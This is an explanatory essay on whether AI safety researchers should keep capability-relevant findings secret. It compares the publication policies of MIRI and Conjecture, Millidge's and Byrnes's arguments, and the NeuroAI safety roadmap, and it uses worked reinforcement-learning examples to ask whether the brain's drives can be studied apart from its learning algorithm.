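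The worry about capabilities was that nobody could predict where a deep insight would lead. Soares illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single rounded number, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If MIRI's results were like that, the institute should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't sort pictures of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning. Soares thought a successful theory of alignment could resemble either one and that finding out which might take years, so he favoured long delays before release. He added that the danger would be smaller if AGI was already close, since a new theory would have less time to influence how people built it.

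Secrecy also seemed to help MIRI's researchers think. They had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked. At closed retreats, where everyone understood that nothing would be passed on without a long approval process, researchers reported thinking more freely and discussing a wider range of ideas. Critics easily miss this benefit of secrecy, though the only evidence for it is the researchers' own reports. Under the new policy, they could have an idea, discuss it with colleagues, and worry about its dangers only when someone wanted to release it.

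MIRI expected this policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, persuade donors and get useful criticism from outsiders. It also expected to do less to help people working on the same problems elsewhere. Soares called these drawbacks substantial but expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research overall.

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he reported that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Progress had been too slow, and he and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He didn't know whether the researchers had carried out the project badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other research remained private by default, although the institute published some theoretical work. By January 2024, according to the *MIRI 2024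 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute expected to put policy and public communication ahead of research, and it wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than humans.

Secrecy can't fairly be blamed for the failure, since researchers who publish everything haven't solved alignment either. But it left fewer people able to find any mistake in the theory. It is also hard to say whether the policy prevented any harm. The project sought a replacement for gradient descent, but companies have since used gradient descent to build very powerful AI, so the unpublished results may have had little to offer them.

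### Conjecture's written policy

Conjecture, an AI safety company founded in 2022, turned the same concern into detailed rules for its staff. Its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) divides projects into secret, private and public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project, while members of named groups, such as the staff of another safety organisation, may know about a private one. Byrnes and other outside researchers gave feedback on the policy.

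The company justified the lists with a calculation. If each person has probability p of keeping every secret, and people leak independently, the probability that all n people keep them is pⁿ. For 30 people, that is 74 percent if p is 0.99, 21 percent if p is 0.95 and 4 percent if p is 0.90. A secret that everyone in a medium-sized company knows will probably get out, even if most of the staff are very reliable.

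At Conjecture, any new project that could conceivably advance capabilities starts out secret. Every project member and the infohazard coordinator, a role then held by chief executive Connor Leahy, must agree before it becomes private. Making it public requires agreement from every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders, whom the company was still choosing when it released the policy. Anyone who deliberately leaks a secret loses their job.

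The policy covers the company's research interests as well as its discoveries. For example, an employee must not tell outsiders that the company is interested in a particular technique for training networks faster, even if the technique is already published.

Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* also allows employees to listen if someone at a social gathering mentions an idea related to a secret project, but they must not discuss the project in return, even if they may never meet that person again. They should not tell their romantic partners about it either. The company recognised that this could be lonely, particularly for young immigrants who mostly socialised with colleagues, and that lonely people are more likely to reveal secrets. It considered letting a trusted friend know the outline of a secret project, without the technical details, so that the employee could confide in someone.

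Some readers expected the rules to slow everything down. One warned that consensus decisions don't suit an organisation that needs to move fast, and that outside reviewers can make a decision take months instead of days. This reader also worried that Leahy would have nobody to discuss strategy with, because only he would know all the secrets. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, since each of them gains a veto.

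Four months later, Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) reported that many people had praised the policy but that no other organisation had publicly committed to a similar one. Conjecture knew of one that had done so privately. AI companies were releasing more capable models as fast as before. Conjecture also judged that most of its efforts, including its published research, had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It decided to publish ordinary work sooner and with less polish, so that others could criticise it, and to keep the policy for dangerous information.

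Four months is too short to judge rules meant to prevent rare disasters. In *Orthogonal*, the announcement of her organisation, Leake later called the policy a sensible precedent. She planned to publish most of Orthogonal's work as unlisted posts, which people can read if they are given the link. She has also unlisted some of her own earlier posts because she thought people were careless about exfohazards.

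### What would happen to the cortical finding

The researcher with the cortical finding would face different demands under each approach.

| Approach | Who hears about the finding | Who decides | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leake | Trusted alignment researchers, or nobody | The discoverer | Neuroscientists can't check or correct it |
| Ruthenis | Whoever the discoverer tells | The discoverer, unless a listener learns it independently | Listeners who think it is wrong can't say so in public |
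| MIRI | Colleagues at the institute | The institute | Outside researchers can't build on it |
| Conjecture | People on a written list | All project members, the coordinator and, for publication, most of the outside reviewers | Release is slow, and one member can block it |

MIRI would have little reason to hesitate over this case. The finding is closer to probability theory than to interval arithmetic, and more immediately useful to an AI engineer than either. Conjecture's staff also could not tell outsiders that someone else's published cortex paper interested them if they thought it contained a way to train networks faster.

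Ruthenis's rule protects cautious people from careless listeners. Unlike the other three rules, though, it does not tell the discoverer whether to publish, so it offers no protection if the discoverer is careless. A discoverer who considers a finding harmless may put it online even if every colleague thinks publishing it would be disastrous.

MIRI and Conjecture could also rely on staff who had agreed to work in secret. A neuroscientist at a university usually has students who need publications to start a career, and co-authors who may never have heard of AI safety. To keep a finding private, the neuroscientist would have to persuade all of them, and some would have to give up credit for years of work.

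Secrecy would work very differently at a company that builds AI. If such a company discovered the cortical learning rule and kept it secret, its own engineers could use it immediately, while safety researchers elsewhere would not know to prepare for it. Tan (2026), in *Writing*, suspects that the leading AI companies hold alignment research that they can never publish because it would reveal too much about how they train their models.

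## The case for publishing openly

Some researchers would publish far more than Leake or Conjecture would. They argue either that secrecy does more damage than publishing the ideas would, or that people must understand the whole brain, including how it learns, to make AI safe.

### What secrecy costs

Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher who had worked at Conjecture, began alignment research believing that people should keep dangerous ideas secret. By 2023 he had seen how secrecy worked in practice, and he wrote an essay urging colleagues to use it only in exceptional cases. He accepts that some ideas are dangerous, and says that someone who finds a way to train networks a hundred times faster should generally not share it. But he argues that safety researchers treat far too many ordinary ideas the same way.

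The most obvious drawback of keeping an idea secret is that outsiders can't criticize it. They may know that others have already tried it, or see at once why it can't work. People with a secret idea rarely test it either, because testing a way to make AI more powerful looks like the work they want to avoid. But machine learning ideas are hard to judge without tests. Many clever ones fail in large networks, and some of the most successful sounded foolish at first.

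Secrecy also leads people to overrate their ideas. Searching the literature properly is tedious, and someone who has decided not to pursue an idea has little reason to make the effort. Millidge says people have often told him they had thought of something extremely dangerous. When he later learned what it was, they had reinvented a method that had been public for years and had produced mixed results. Even when a simple idea does not appear in the literature, several doctoral students may have tried and abandoned it, because researchers seldom publish failures.

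In *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, an online discussion of the essay, a commenter gave a possible secondhand example. Some of Conjecture's staff had reportedly thought of chain-of-thought prompting, which means getting a language model to write out its reasoning before it answers. They kept it secret, but other researchers published it soon afterwards. The technique works well, so if the story is true, the staff were right about its value. But the commenter thought the idea would be obvious to any schoolteacher, and the staff's secrecy can't have delayed its publication much.

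Millidge also thinks that secrecy encourages people to exaggerate. A person who claims to have a dangerous secret seems clever and responsible, and nobody can check the claim. He compares this to a market in which nobody can bet against an overpriced share. Access to secrets can become a status symbol within an organisation. A dishonest leader can also justify a decision by claiming that the reasons are too dangerous to reveal, or use secrecy rules to threaten whistleblowers.

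These are Millidge's own observations, and he gives no figures for how often any of this happens. MIRI's researchers, by contrast, reported thinking more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private, but they had capable colleagues to criticise those ideas. Millidge's argument applies most strongly to researchers who tell nobody about their work, as Leake recommends for those without a safe way to share it.

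### Many hands or a few

Millidge suspects that safety researchers secretly expect a genius to solve alignment. He says progress in most fields comes from many people building on one another's work. He doesn't think sharing secrets within a trusted group solves the problem, because the group would soon have more secrets to assess than it could handle, and most of the ideas alignment needs will probably come from people outside it. Einstein, for example, was an unknown patent clerk who could have achieved little if physicists had circulated their work only among professors at a few elite universities.

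Capabilities researchers already share their work and learn quickly from experiments. Millidge therefore expects secrecy to leave safety researchers even further behind.

Some readers of the essay thought he underestimated how much individuals matter. One cited Claude Shannon, who founded information theory at Bell Labs in the 1940s. Shannon showed that the information in any signal and the capacity of any channel can both be measured in bits, and that a sender can transmit a signal with as few errors as desired if it needs less than the channel's capacity. Most engineers had assumed that different kinds of message needed different kinds of line, and this reader could find no sign that anyone else was close to the result. By contrast, several groups were working towards the transistor, so its inventors probably affected its timing less. Another reader doubted that Shannon made much practical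 difference, because engineers with the first digital computers would soon have devised error-correcting codes without his theory.

Two participants in the discussion thought the transistor differed from information theory because everyone could see the need for a better switch, but hardly anyone knew there was a general problem of information to solve. Thousands of scientists know that the cortex's learning algorithm is an open problem, so in this respect it resembles the transistor. But their theories still contradict one another, so the solution may depend on someone asking an unexpected question.

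The case for openness also depends on whether alignment or capabilities would gain more from it. One reader pointed out that safety researchers need to close a gap, so faster alignment research doesn't help if capabilities speed up even more. Another proposed comparing how long silence would delay capabilities with how long the secrecy procedures would delay alignment. If keeping an idea secret would slow capabilities by a week and alignment by a month, the researcher should publish. This comparison is fairer than Leake's because it counts the harm from secrecy as well as the harm from publication, but researchers can seldom estimate either delay.

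### Millidge's four conditions and Byrnes's reply

Millidge would let people call an idea hazardous only if they had strong experimental evidence that it met four conditions. Byrnes joined the discussion of Millidge's essay partly to dispute its title. He considers the idea that some information is dangerous perfectly valid, and he read the essay as a complaint about too much secrecy rather than an attack on that idea. He called the complaint plausible but left open whether it was true, and he thought each case needs its own judgement. He accepted that the four conditions might have been an improvement where Millidge worked, but he objected to them as a general rule.

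| Millidge's condition | Byrnes's objection |
|---|---|
| The idea advances capabilities substantially, by more than the median paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference | An early part of a new kind of AI may not improve anything yet |
| It works in real machine learning systems at scale | The same part may do nothing at all until somebody invents the other parts |
| The machine learning community doesn't already know it reasonably well | Somebody has probably proposed the most dangerous ideas already, and the danger comes when people start to listen |
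| It has no implications for safety | An idea can be worth withholding even if it has some, for instance if others will soon publish it anyway |

Byrnes would start by asking what exactly a person is thinking of saying, to whom, and in what setting, rather than whether the idea is hazardous. Suppose that general AI needs some new principle. Somebody has probably already suggested the right one, but it hasn't caught on because it sounds implausible or confusing, or because nobody has made it work. If an unknown person suggests it again, nothing much will happen, since unknown people make such claims all the time. The effect might be greater if the speaker were a leader of the field giving a keynote at NeurIPS, an unusually persuasive writer, someone who controls research funding, or a programmer releasing code that others can run immediately.

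He objects to the second condition by comparing AI to aircraft. In a world with modern aeroplanes but no rockets, the first rockets would perform far worse than the planes, and for a long time they wouldn't fly at all because nobody would have invented the fuel. Inventing it would be a big step towards space travel, but it wouldn't make any aeroplane faster. If today's AI systems are the aeroplanes and AGI is the rocket, a test on today's systems will miss the most important discoveries.

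In Byrnes's opinion, the most hazardous AI work in the world was being done by little-known theoretical neuroscientists whose models did nothing very impressive. He reasons that a full understanding of the brain would be enough to build a powerful AI, so each piece of that understanding is a step towards one, even if it is useless alone.

The cortical finding shows the strength of his reply. The researcher has no evidence that the new learning rule improves any AI system, and the rule has some value for safety, so it isn't hazardous under Millidge's conditions. To show that the rule was hazardous, the researcher would first have to build a large AI system that used it, and by then the warning would be too late to help much.

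But Byrnes doesn't answer the complaint about feedback, which is more serious for rocket parts than for aeroplane parts. A model of the cortex that does nothing impressive may be a component of a future AGI, or it may be wrong, as most of the competing theories must be. Someone who keeps such a theory secret can easily go on believing in its importance for years, and claim the status Millidge describes without ever having to show results.

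Byrnes suggests that a researcher with a doubtful idea could leave it unpublished and work on something else, which would waste little effort if the idea turned out to be wrong. This is good advice for people who can set the idea aside, but it doesn't help those who want to build on it in private and may spend years on a mistake that an outsider would have noticed.

His two main points are also in tension. If nobody listens to unknown people, obscure neuroscientists should be fairly harmless unless someone later finds their papers and combines their ideas. That was already possible when Byrnes replied to the essay, and it has become easier since, because AI systems can now read a large literature and test ideas from it in code. On the other hand, large language models have advanced so far without help from these neuroscientists that the essay's ranking of their work as the most hazardous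 in the world is harder to defend in 2026.

Byrnes attributes part of his disagreement with Millidge to their different jobs. Millidge was closer to mainstream capabilities research, and Byrnes understood that Conjecture wanted to be ahead of everyone else in some areas of it. Thousands of people test ideas in that field, so others have often already discovered or rejected what someone is keeping secret. Far fewer people try to turn theories of the cortex into working AI. Byrnes can also do most of his alignment research without advancing capabilities, so staying silent about the cortex hinders his work less than it would hinder someone whose job is training networks.

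### Studying the whole brain for safety

The other argument for openness comes mainly from neuroscientists. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) evaluates eight ways brain research could make AI safer. NeuroAI is AI research that draws on neuroscience. The Amaranth Foundation, a charity that funds research on ageing and the brain, released the roadmap of about 100 pages in November 2024.

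The roadmap starts from the premise that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence, and that they can explore the world safely, grasp what others mean and cooperate. It traces these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. On this view, people who refuse to study the learning algorithms are ignoring one of the sources of human safety.

Mineault and his co-authors acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own groups and are easy to manipulate, so they propose to copy only useful properties. They look for three kinds of benefit: robustness (an AI copes with unexpected situations), specification (it does what people intend, not merely what they literally asked for) and assurance (people can check whether it is working properly).

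The last column below applies Byrnes's division of the brain to the eight routes.

| Route | Intended safety benefit | Role of the learning subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse-engineer the senses | AI that is hard to fool with altered images or sounds | Central: researchers copy what the sensory cortex has learned |
| Build virtual animals and people from recordings of brains and behaviour | Human-like caution and habits | Large: the models imitate its activity |
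| Simulate brains neuron by neuron | AI with human values | Large: a good simulation needs its learning rules |
| Build AI from modules that resemble human thought | Parts that people can inspect one by one | Indirect: the models come mainly from behaviour |
| Fine-tune AI on brain recordings | AI that reaches decisions as people do | Central: most of the recordings come from the cortex |
| Train AI in stages that follow evolution | Fewer inhuman mistakes and a better balance between goals | Indirect: the stages supply a starting point for learning |
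| Infer what the brain is trying to achieve | Goals compatible with human ones | Shared: the route covers the cortex as well as innate drives |
| Use neuroscience methods to look inside AI | Earlier detection of deception and other faults | Small: researchers borrow methods, not the brain's algorithms |

Most of these routes concern what the cortex has learned and how it represents the world, not its learning rule, so the conflict with Byrnes is smaller than it first appears. For example, a recording of how a monkey's visual cortex responds to photographs doesn't directly show how the cortex came to respond that way.

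### How the routes would work

The first route starts from a weakness of AI image classifiers. An attacker can change a photograph of a chihuahua so slightly that no human would notice, and a classifier will confidently call it a microwave. To learn why people aren't fooled, researchers would build a "digital twin" of a sensory area, a neural network trained to predict how the area's neurons respond to any image. They could examine the twin far more easily than a living brain. Mineault and colleagues estimate that a good twin of a neuron in the primary visual cortex would need about 3 hours of recording in a macaque and 8 in a mouse.

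They also tested in simulation whether robustness can pass from one network to another. They trained a "teacher" network to resist attack, as a stand-in for the brain, and then trained "students" on a simple artificial dataset. With the smallest amount of data, students that learned only the teacher's answers were right 45 percent of the time under attack, while those that also learned to match its internal activity reached 62 percent. But students trained directly on altered examples, the standard defence, reached 68 percent, and combining the two methods added at most about one point. In a second test, on small photographs, the benefit of matching disappeared when the teacher's activity was noisy, as brain recordings are. They conclude that brain data offer only a narrow direct path to robustness, though they hope the brain's principles will inspire better methods.

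Fine-tuning on brain recordings is meant to teach an AI how people reach a decision as well as what they decide. This could help with moral judgement or emotional understanding, which people find hard to explain. The results so far are more encouraging for capabilities than for safety. Speech models fine-tuned on brain scans of people listening to stories improved at speech recognition and other language tasks. When researchers fine-tuned language models on scans of people making moral decisions, they found no effect, perhaps because they had too little data. More recent work has continued to focus on capabilities. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) cites a 2025 study that used brain data to improve language models' multilingual understanding.

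The neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote the roadmap's chapter on evolution. He wants AI to master movement and perception first, then cooperation, and only later language and abstract thought. He hopes such an AI would share enough basic machinery with humans to be "domesticated", as dogs were. It would also make fewer "alien errors", such as mistaking a cow on a beach for a camel because of the sand.

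Zador illustrates the advantage with a search problem. If a good design depends on 20 choices between left and right, someone searching blindly may have to try 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. Four known waypoints would divide the search into five stretches of four choices each, leaving at most 5 × 2⁴ = 80 paths to try. In general, N choices divided into k equal stretches require at most k × 2^(N/k) attempts instead of 2^N.

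This toy model assumes that somebody already knows the right waypoints, but it shows why the method would appeal to builders who care nothing about safety. If the method worked, they could find capable designs with far less searching. Zador also expects it to save data and computing power.

The route closest to Byrnes's own work is inferring what the brain is trying to achieve. One method uses dopamine cells, which seem to report reward prediction errors. Writing δ for the prediction error, a researcher can rearrange the usual formula to recover the reward:

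r = δ − γV(s′) + V(s)

On the robot mouse's second run, with γ = 0.9, the step from A to B produces an error of 0.45. A has a value of 0 and B has a value of 0.5, so the reward is 0.45 − 0.9 × 0.5 + 0 = 0, which is correct because there is no cheese at B. The step from B to the cheese produces an error of 0.5. Nothing follows the cheese, so the reward is 0.5 − 0 + 0.5 = 1.

In a real brain, the researcher would also have to estimate the values, which requires a model of how the animal learns them. Dopamine signals differ between cells and change with the animal's state, such as when it has eaten enough. The result could still be useful for safety, because many human rewards fade once a need is met, and an AI with similar rewards would have less reason to pursue a single goal without limit.

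Mineault and colleagues praise Byrnes's series as a valuable synthesis and agree with him that social instincts matter. However, their summary leaves out his warning about the learning algorithms and even describes a focus on those algorithms as part of his framework.

The two programmes conflict most clearly over simulating a brain neuron by neuron. Supporters hope that people could understand a simulated human as they understand one another, and that it would inherit human values. The roadmap sees problems with both hopes, since a simulation might think much faster than any person and human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. It also says that researchers would need to find out how connections between neurons change with experience, which is the knowledge Byrnes most wants people not to pursue.

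### What the roadmap says about capabilities

The roadmap recognises the danger of speeding up AI. It says that NeuroAI has mostly increased capabilities and that some ways of copying the brain could raise the risks, and it favours approaches that improve safety "while not drastically increasing capability". Yet none of its eight evaluations estimates how much a route would speed up AI, and it doesn't say how large an increase would count as drastic. Leake would reject even a small increase in capability if it outweighed the gain in safety.

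The two effects are also hard to separate. A self-driving car that copes with unfamiliar roads is both safer and a better product. The post *Confusion about neuroscience/cognitive science as a danger* expresses uncertainty about the question and particular wariness of alignment work that also serves capabilities. It describes brain research as potentially both very useful and very harmful.

Mineault and his co-authors reply, in effect, that nobody can predict which features of the brain matter for safety. If researchers study only the problems the brain solves, or only its algorithms, they may miss the detail that makes people robust. Relying on detailed simulations alone would probably take many years and waste a lot of computing power, so they recommend studying the brain at every level. Leake starts from much the same uncertainty but recommends silence, whereas Mineault's group worries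 more about the safety methods that nobody will find. Byrnes is more confident than either, and thinks he can already tell that details of the learning algorithms will hardly help safety. If robustness turns out to depend on those details, his ranking will be wrong.

The papers largely take open publication for granted. They recommend sharing recordings, trained models and standard tests, and Zador proposes an open-source platform for his evolutionary training. Large shared datasets need many contributors, so few of these projects could go ahead under Conjecture's rules.

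### Medicine and the pace of neuroscience

*NeuroAI for AI safety*, a shorter version for AI safety readers, also gives a reason for going ahead that doesn't depend on AI. It calls the programme "default good" because, even if it does much less for AI safety than its authors hope, better tools would help scientists understand the brain and treat neurological disease. Brain implants already treat Parkinson's disease, and researchers are developing others that restore speech.

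The medical argument supports doing more neuroscience, but it applies to some discoveries much more than to others. A doctor can use a better implant without knowing the cortex's learning algorithm, so a researcher who defends publishing that algorithm on medical grounds would have to name a treatment that depends on it. Research on the hypothalamus has medical value, particularly for obesity, and Byrnes wants more of it. Neither the roadmap nor the shorter version weighs the medical benefit of any particular discovery against the risk that it hastens AGI.

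Mineault makes a similar case for an "all-of-the-above" approach in *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an article for neuroscientists in The Transmitter. He argues that companies will keep building AI agents because automation is profitable, so neuroscientists should find out now what makes brains dependable. In *NeuroAI for AI safety*, a talk at the Devcon 7 conference, Mineault (2024) connects this work to d/acc, a movement to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack. He thus appeals to the same principle of differential development as people who would hold brain research back.

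Timing is a serious difficulty for his side. The roadmap admits that neuroscience has been far too slow to influence AI. It estimates that the number of neurons scientists can record electrically at one time doubles every 5.2 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. AI computing power therefore doubles between six and ten times while electrical recording doubles once. The roadmap calls for much more money for brain research to close the gap, but that money would presumably speed up the research on learning algorithms too.

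### Follow-up work in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have since taken up the idea that a more brain-like AI would be safer. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that such an AI would be less alien, so people could understand, train and correct it in more familiar ways, as they do with other humans and with animals. But the paper considers the roadmap's methods rather ambitious. It says detailed digital twins are becoming feasible for fruit flies, but that scaling them up to rodents or humans will be prohibitively difficult.

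People disagree about how familiar a "brain-like" AGI would be. Byrnes expects a machine with a human-like learning algorithm to be very alien if its builders leave out the human drives. To make it familiar, they would also have to copy the parts of the brain that produce those drives, but engineers may find the learning algorithm the most profitable part to copy.

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) recommends adding three features of mammalian brains to large AI models: the ability to act, knowledge built from reusable parts, and episodic memory (memory of particular events). The paper presents these as ways to make AI safer and easier to interpret. An AI that could act in the world and remember its experiences would also be more capable, and the paper lists efficiency as one of its aims.

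The April roadmap *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) puts capabilities first. It grew out of a workshop that the US National Science Foundation convened in August 2025. An earlier *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) report, from January, had listed questions about alignment, certifiably safe robots and efficiency. The April roadmap is organised around three weaknesses of current AI: it deals poorly with the physical world, it learns in ways that leave it brittle, and it uses too much energy and data. The proposed remedies include several principles of brain learning, such as how chemical signals control learning at different scales. The abstract lists ethics, along with training, hardware and common standards, among the conditions that institutions should provide. Byrnes fears an AGI that learns quickly on cheap hardware, so this programme's success would give him reason for alarm.

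## Can the drives be studied without revealing the learning algorithm?

Byrnes's advice to work on the hypothalamus and leave the cortex alone makes sense only if a scientist can explain what people want without also explaining how they learn. In *Conclusion* (2026), the post that contains his star ratings, he separates the question of how the brain's reinforcement learning algorithm works from the question of what exactly its reward function is. He thinks nearly everything about the algorithm, including how the brain updates its world model and estimates value, would help someone build a powerful AI, but most facts about the reward function would not.

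### One learning rule, two rewards

The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives him a reason to expect this difference. Like the robot mouse in the cheese example, an agent learns from its prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The agent then changes its value estimate V(s) by α × δ, where α is the learning rate and δ is the prediction error. The reward function supplies only the reward r, which is used to compute δ. Everything else belongs to the learning algorithm, including α, the discount factor γ and the way the agent stores its values.

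Suppose two robot mice run the same program, with α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and all values starting at zero. A corridor leads to two doors, with a piece of cheese behind the left door and another mouse behind the right. A run ends when the robot reaches either one. The first robot's reward function gives 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 for reaching the mouse, and the second robot's gives the reverse.

An experimenter starts each robot twice at each door. On the cheese-lover's first run through the left door, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 1, so that door's value rises to 0.5. On the second, the error is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the value rises to 0.75. The right door's value stays at zero. The company-lover ends up with 0.75 for the right door and zero for the left. If the experimenter now puts either robot in the corridor and it walks to its favourite door, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.75 − 0 = 0.675.

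The robots have different drives, but they learned at the same speed and by the same rule. Someone who read only the reward function of the company-seeking robot would find out what drives it but nothing about how to build a machine that learns.

Programmers already rely on this. Byrnes (2026) notes in *Two subsystems* that the same learning algorithm can become very good at chess or at Go, depending on the reward and the data. The chess reward for AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Anyone could publish that rule without helping a competitor build AlphaZero.

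Neuroscientists also rely on the separation between learning and drives when they use cheese or electric shocks to study learning. But their success shows only that people can study learning without understanding drives. Byrnes also needs it to be true that people can study drives without understanding learning.

Some evidence suggests that the drives can be studied without revealing the learning algorithm. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) cites experiments in which scientists made rodents feel thirst, itch, nausea or social isolation by stimulating particular groups of cells in the steering subsystem. When doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus in human patients, some felt despair or shame, and others became extremely generous. Asterisk reports that Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found a hypothalamic circuit in mice that makes isolation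 unpleasant and drives the animals to seek company. Scientists can find circuits like these without a theory of how the cortex learns.

Inferring rewards from dopamine signals requires a model of how the animal learns, so it does not separate the study of drives from the study of the learning algorithm. A researcher who wants to avoid learning algorithms would do better to study the hypothalamus directly.

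### Counting cell types

In reinforcement learning programs, the reward function and the learning algorithm are separate pieces of code. Byrnes claims that the brain also keeps them separate, in different regions. Chen and Macosko, two neuroscientists who helped map the cells of the mouse brain, found a difference between these regions that fits his claim.

A neuron uses only some of its genes, and its RNA shows which ones. Scientists can therefore sort neurons into types by reading their RNA. In 2023 several groups published atlases of the whole mouse brain made this way, with thousands of cell types.

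The atlases showed the greatest variety of cell types deep in the brain, in the brainstem, hypothalamus, thalamus and pallidum. Many neuroscientists had expected the cortex to have the most variety, because it handles the most complex thinking, and one of them had estimated that it might have as many as 1,000 types. The cortex, striatum, hippocampus and cerebellum contain far more neurons, but their subregions mostly repeat the same types with modest local differences.

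Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law. If a region has N neurons and T types of neuron, then

T = c × Nᵏ

where c and k are constants. When k is below 1, the number of types grows more slowly than the number of neurons, and Chen and Macosko find this in the learning subsystem. They find k above 1 in the steering subsystem, where larger regions have disproportionately more types. Their text describes the exponents only as "much lower" and "much higher". To see what such a difference could mean, suppose k were 0.2 in one set of regions and 1.2 in the other. A region with ten times as many neurons would then have about 1.6 times as many types in the first case and about 16 times as many in the second.

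They attribute the pattern to what the regions do. A general learning algorithm can run on many copies of the same unit, so evolution could enlarge the cortex by adding copies. The human line took only about 6 million years to double the size of its cortex relative to that of chimpanzees. Innate behaviour needs separate instructions for each case, because a circuit for swallowing doesn't help with vomiting or keeping warm. To swallow safely, an animal must move dozens of muscles in the right order while its brainstem tracks its breathing, so that food doesn't enter the airway.

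Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, suggests why such circuits would need their own cell types. He explains in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (2025), that two neurons can connect without learning if they carry proteins that make them join on contact. For the right pairs to join, different neurons must carry different proteins, so scientists would count them as different types.

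If this is correct, a paper about one circuit in the hypothalamus probably reveals little about the next circuit, and even less about the cortex. That is encouraging for Byrnes, but cell types are indirect evidence about algorithms. A computer chip can run any program with only a few kinds of transistor, so the uniformity of the cortex doesn't show that it runs a single simple algorithm. Variety in the brainstem doesn't show that most of its cells calculate rewards either, since many control breathing, posture and other reflexes. The highly varied regions also include the thalamus, which Chen and Macosko assign to neither subsystem.

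Their interpretation isn't independent of Byrnes, whom they thank for inspiring the idea of the two subsystems and for helping with the writing. The atlases are stronger evidence because scientists made them to catalogue cells, not to test his theory.

### Social instincts and competence

Even if the drives occupy their own part of the brain, they could still affect how intelligent an animal becomes. Byrnes therefore divides the steering subsystem's contents into those that general intelligence needs and those it could do without. He puts the social instincts in the second group, along with hunger, disgust and the fear of spiders.

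His main evidence is again the intelligence of high-functioning sociopaths, a couple of whom he has known very well. He thinks some are even better than most people at handling others.

But sociopaths do have some social drives. Byrnes says only that they seem to lack some of the usual ones. As babies they presumably looked at faces and listened to speech, and they grew up among people who taught them things. They are good evidence that someone can be intelligent without guilt or compassion, but we can learn much less from them about what makes an infant pay attention to other people.

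Byrnes makes an explicit exception for curiosity. In the earlier example, an experimenter placed the robot mice right beside their rewards. Suppose the cheese-loving robot instead starts in a maze so large that it never reaches the cheese. Every reward and value stays at zero, so every prediction error is also zero and the robot learns nothing. If the programmer adds a reward of 0.2 for entering a room for the first time, the next new room produces a prediction error of 0.2, which the robot can learn from. The robot has become more capable without any change to the update rule.

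AI researchers ran into this problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player must do many things correctly before scoring any points. Reinforcement learning programs did badly at it until researchers gave them a form of curiosity.

Byrnes expects a brain-like AGI to need curiosity early in its training, when it knows nothing about the world. Later the programmers could probably switch the drive off. An AGI trying to invent a better solar cell would look for new information anyway, because it would have learned that doing so helps.

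He doubts that curiosity alone would be enough. A curious machine might spend forever studying the shapes of clouds and take no interest in people or technology. Human infants seem to avoid this because the brainstem draws their attention to faces and speech. An AGI might need a similar mechanism.

These exceptions make the hypothalamus and brainstem a less safe subject than Byrnes's ratings may suggest. Among the innate social drives, research on compassion probably does little to help anyone build an AGI, but research on what directs a baby's attention might help more. Machine learning researchers already know the general idea of curiosity, so a paper showing that humans have it would reveal little, whereas a detailed timetable of what infants attend to at each age would be new.

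### How instincts attach to learned ideas

Another difficulty is that people react instinctively to things the genome can't encode. If Jun tells you that Xiu finds you attractive, you may feel delighted, but the same news about Fang may leave you indifferent. The genome contains no rule about Xiu or Fang, and it can't specify which cells in your cortex will come to represent them.

Cognitive scientists call this the symbol grounding problem. Anyone who wants to explain the social instincts has to solve it, and the solution will reveal something about learning. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2026), which grew out of a 2024 post with the same title, sketches a solution that combines four mechanisms.

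The simplest mechanism is a set of innate detectors. The superior colliculus, a visual area in the brainstem, can respond to rough patterns such as the outline of a face. Other detectors respond to voices or to the way people walk. Byrnes thinks they all switch on the same signal in the steering subsystem, which in effect means "I am thinking of another person".

A face detector can't respond to someone in another room. Byrnes therefore adds small learning circuits, mostly in the amygdala and nearby parts of the striatum, that predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose a spider runs towards you and you flinch. Just beforehand, the circuit that predicts flinching had an output of 0.2, when the correct output was 1. To reduce this error, the circuit strengthens its connections from the cortical cells that were active at the time, including those that represent spiders. If a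 friend later tells you there is a spider on your back, those cells become active again and the circuit triggers the flinch, even though you haven't seen the spider.

This could go wrong if you had been daydreaming about Taylor Swift when the spider appeared, because the circuit would then learn to make you flinch at Taylor Swift. Byrnes proposes that the brainstem prevents this by forcing your attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream, and by setting the circuit's learning rate to about zero whenever you are remembering or imagining rather than attending to what you see.

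The last mechanism lets the brain respond to another person's feelings. Usually the cortex's model of your feelings has to match the signals from your own body. Byrnes suggests that when you notice someone else, the brainstem breaks that link for a fraction of a second, and the model settles on whatever feeling best fits that person. A circuit that learned to recognise stress from your own experience then responds to the other person's stress.

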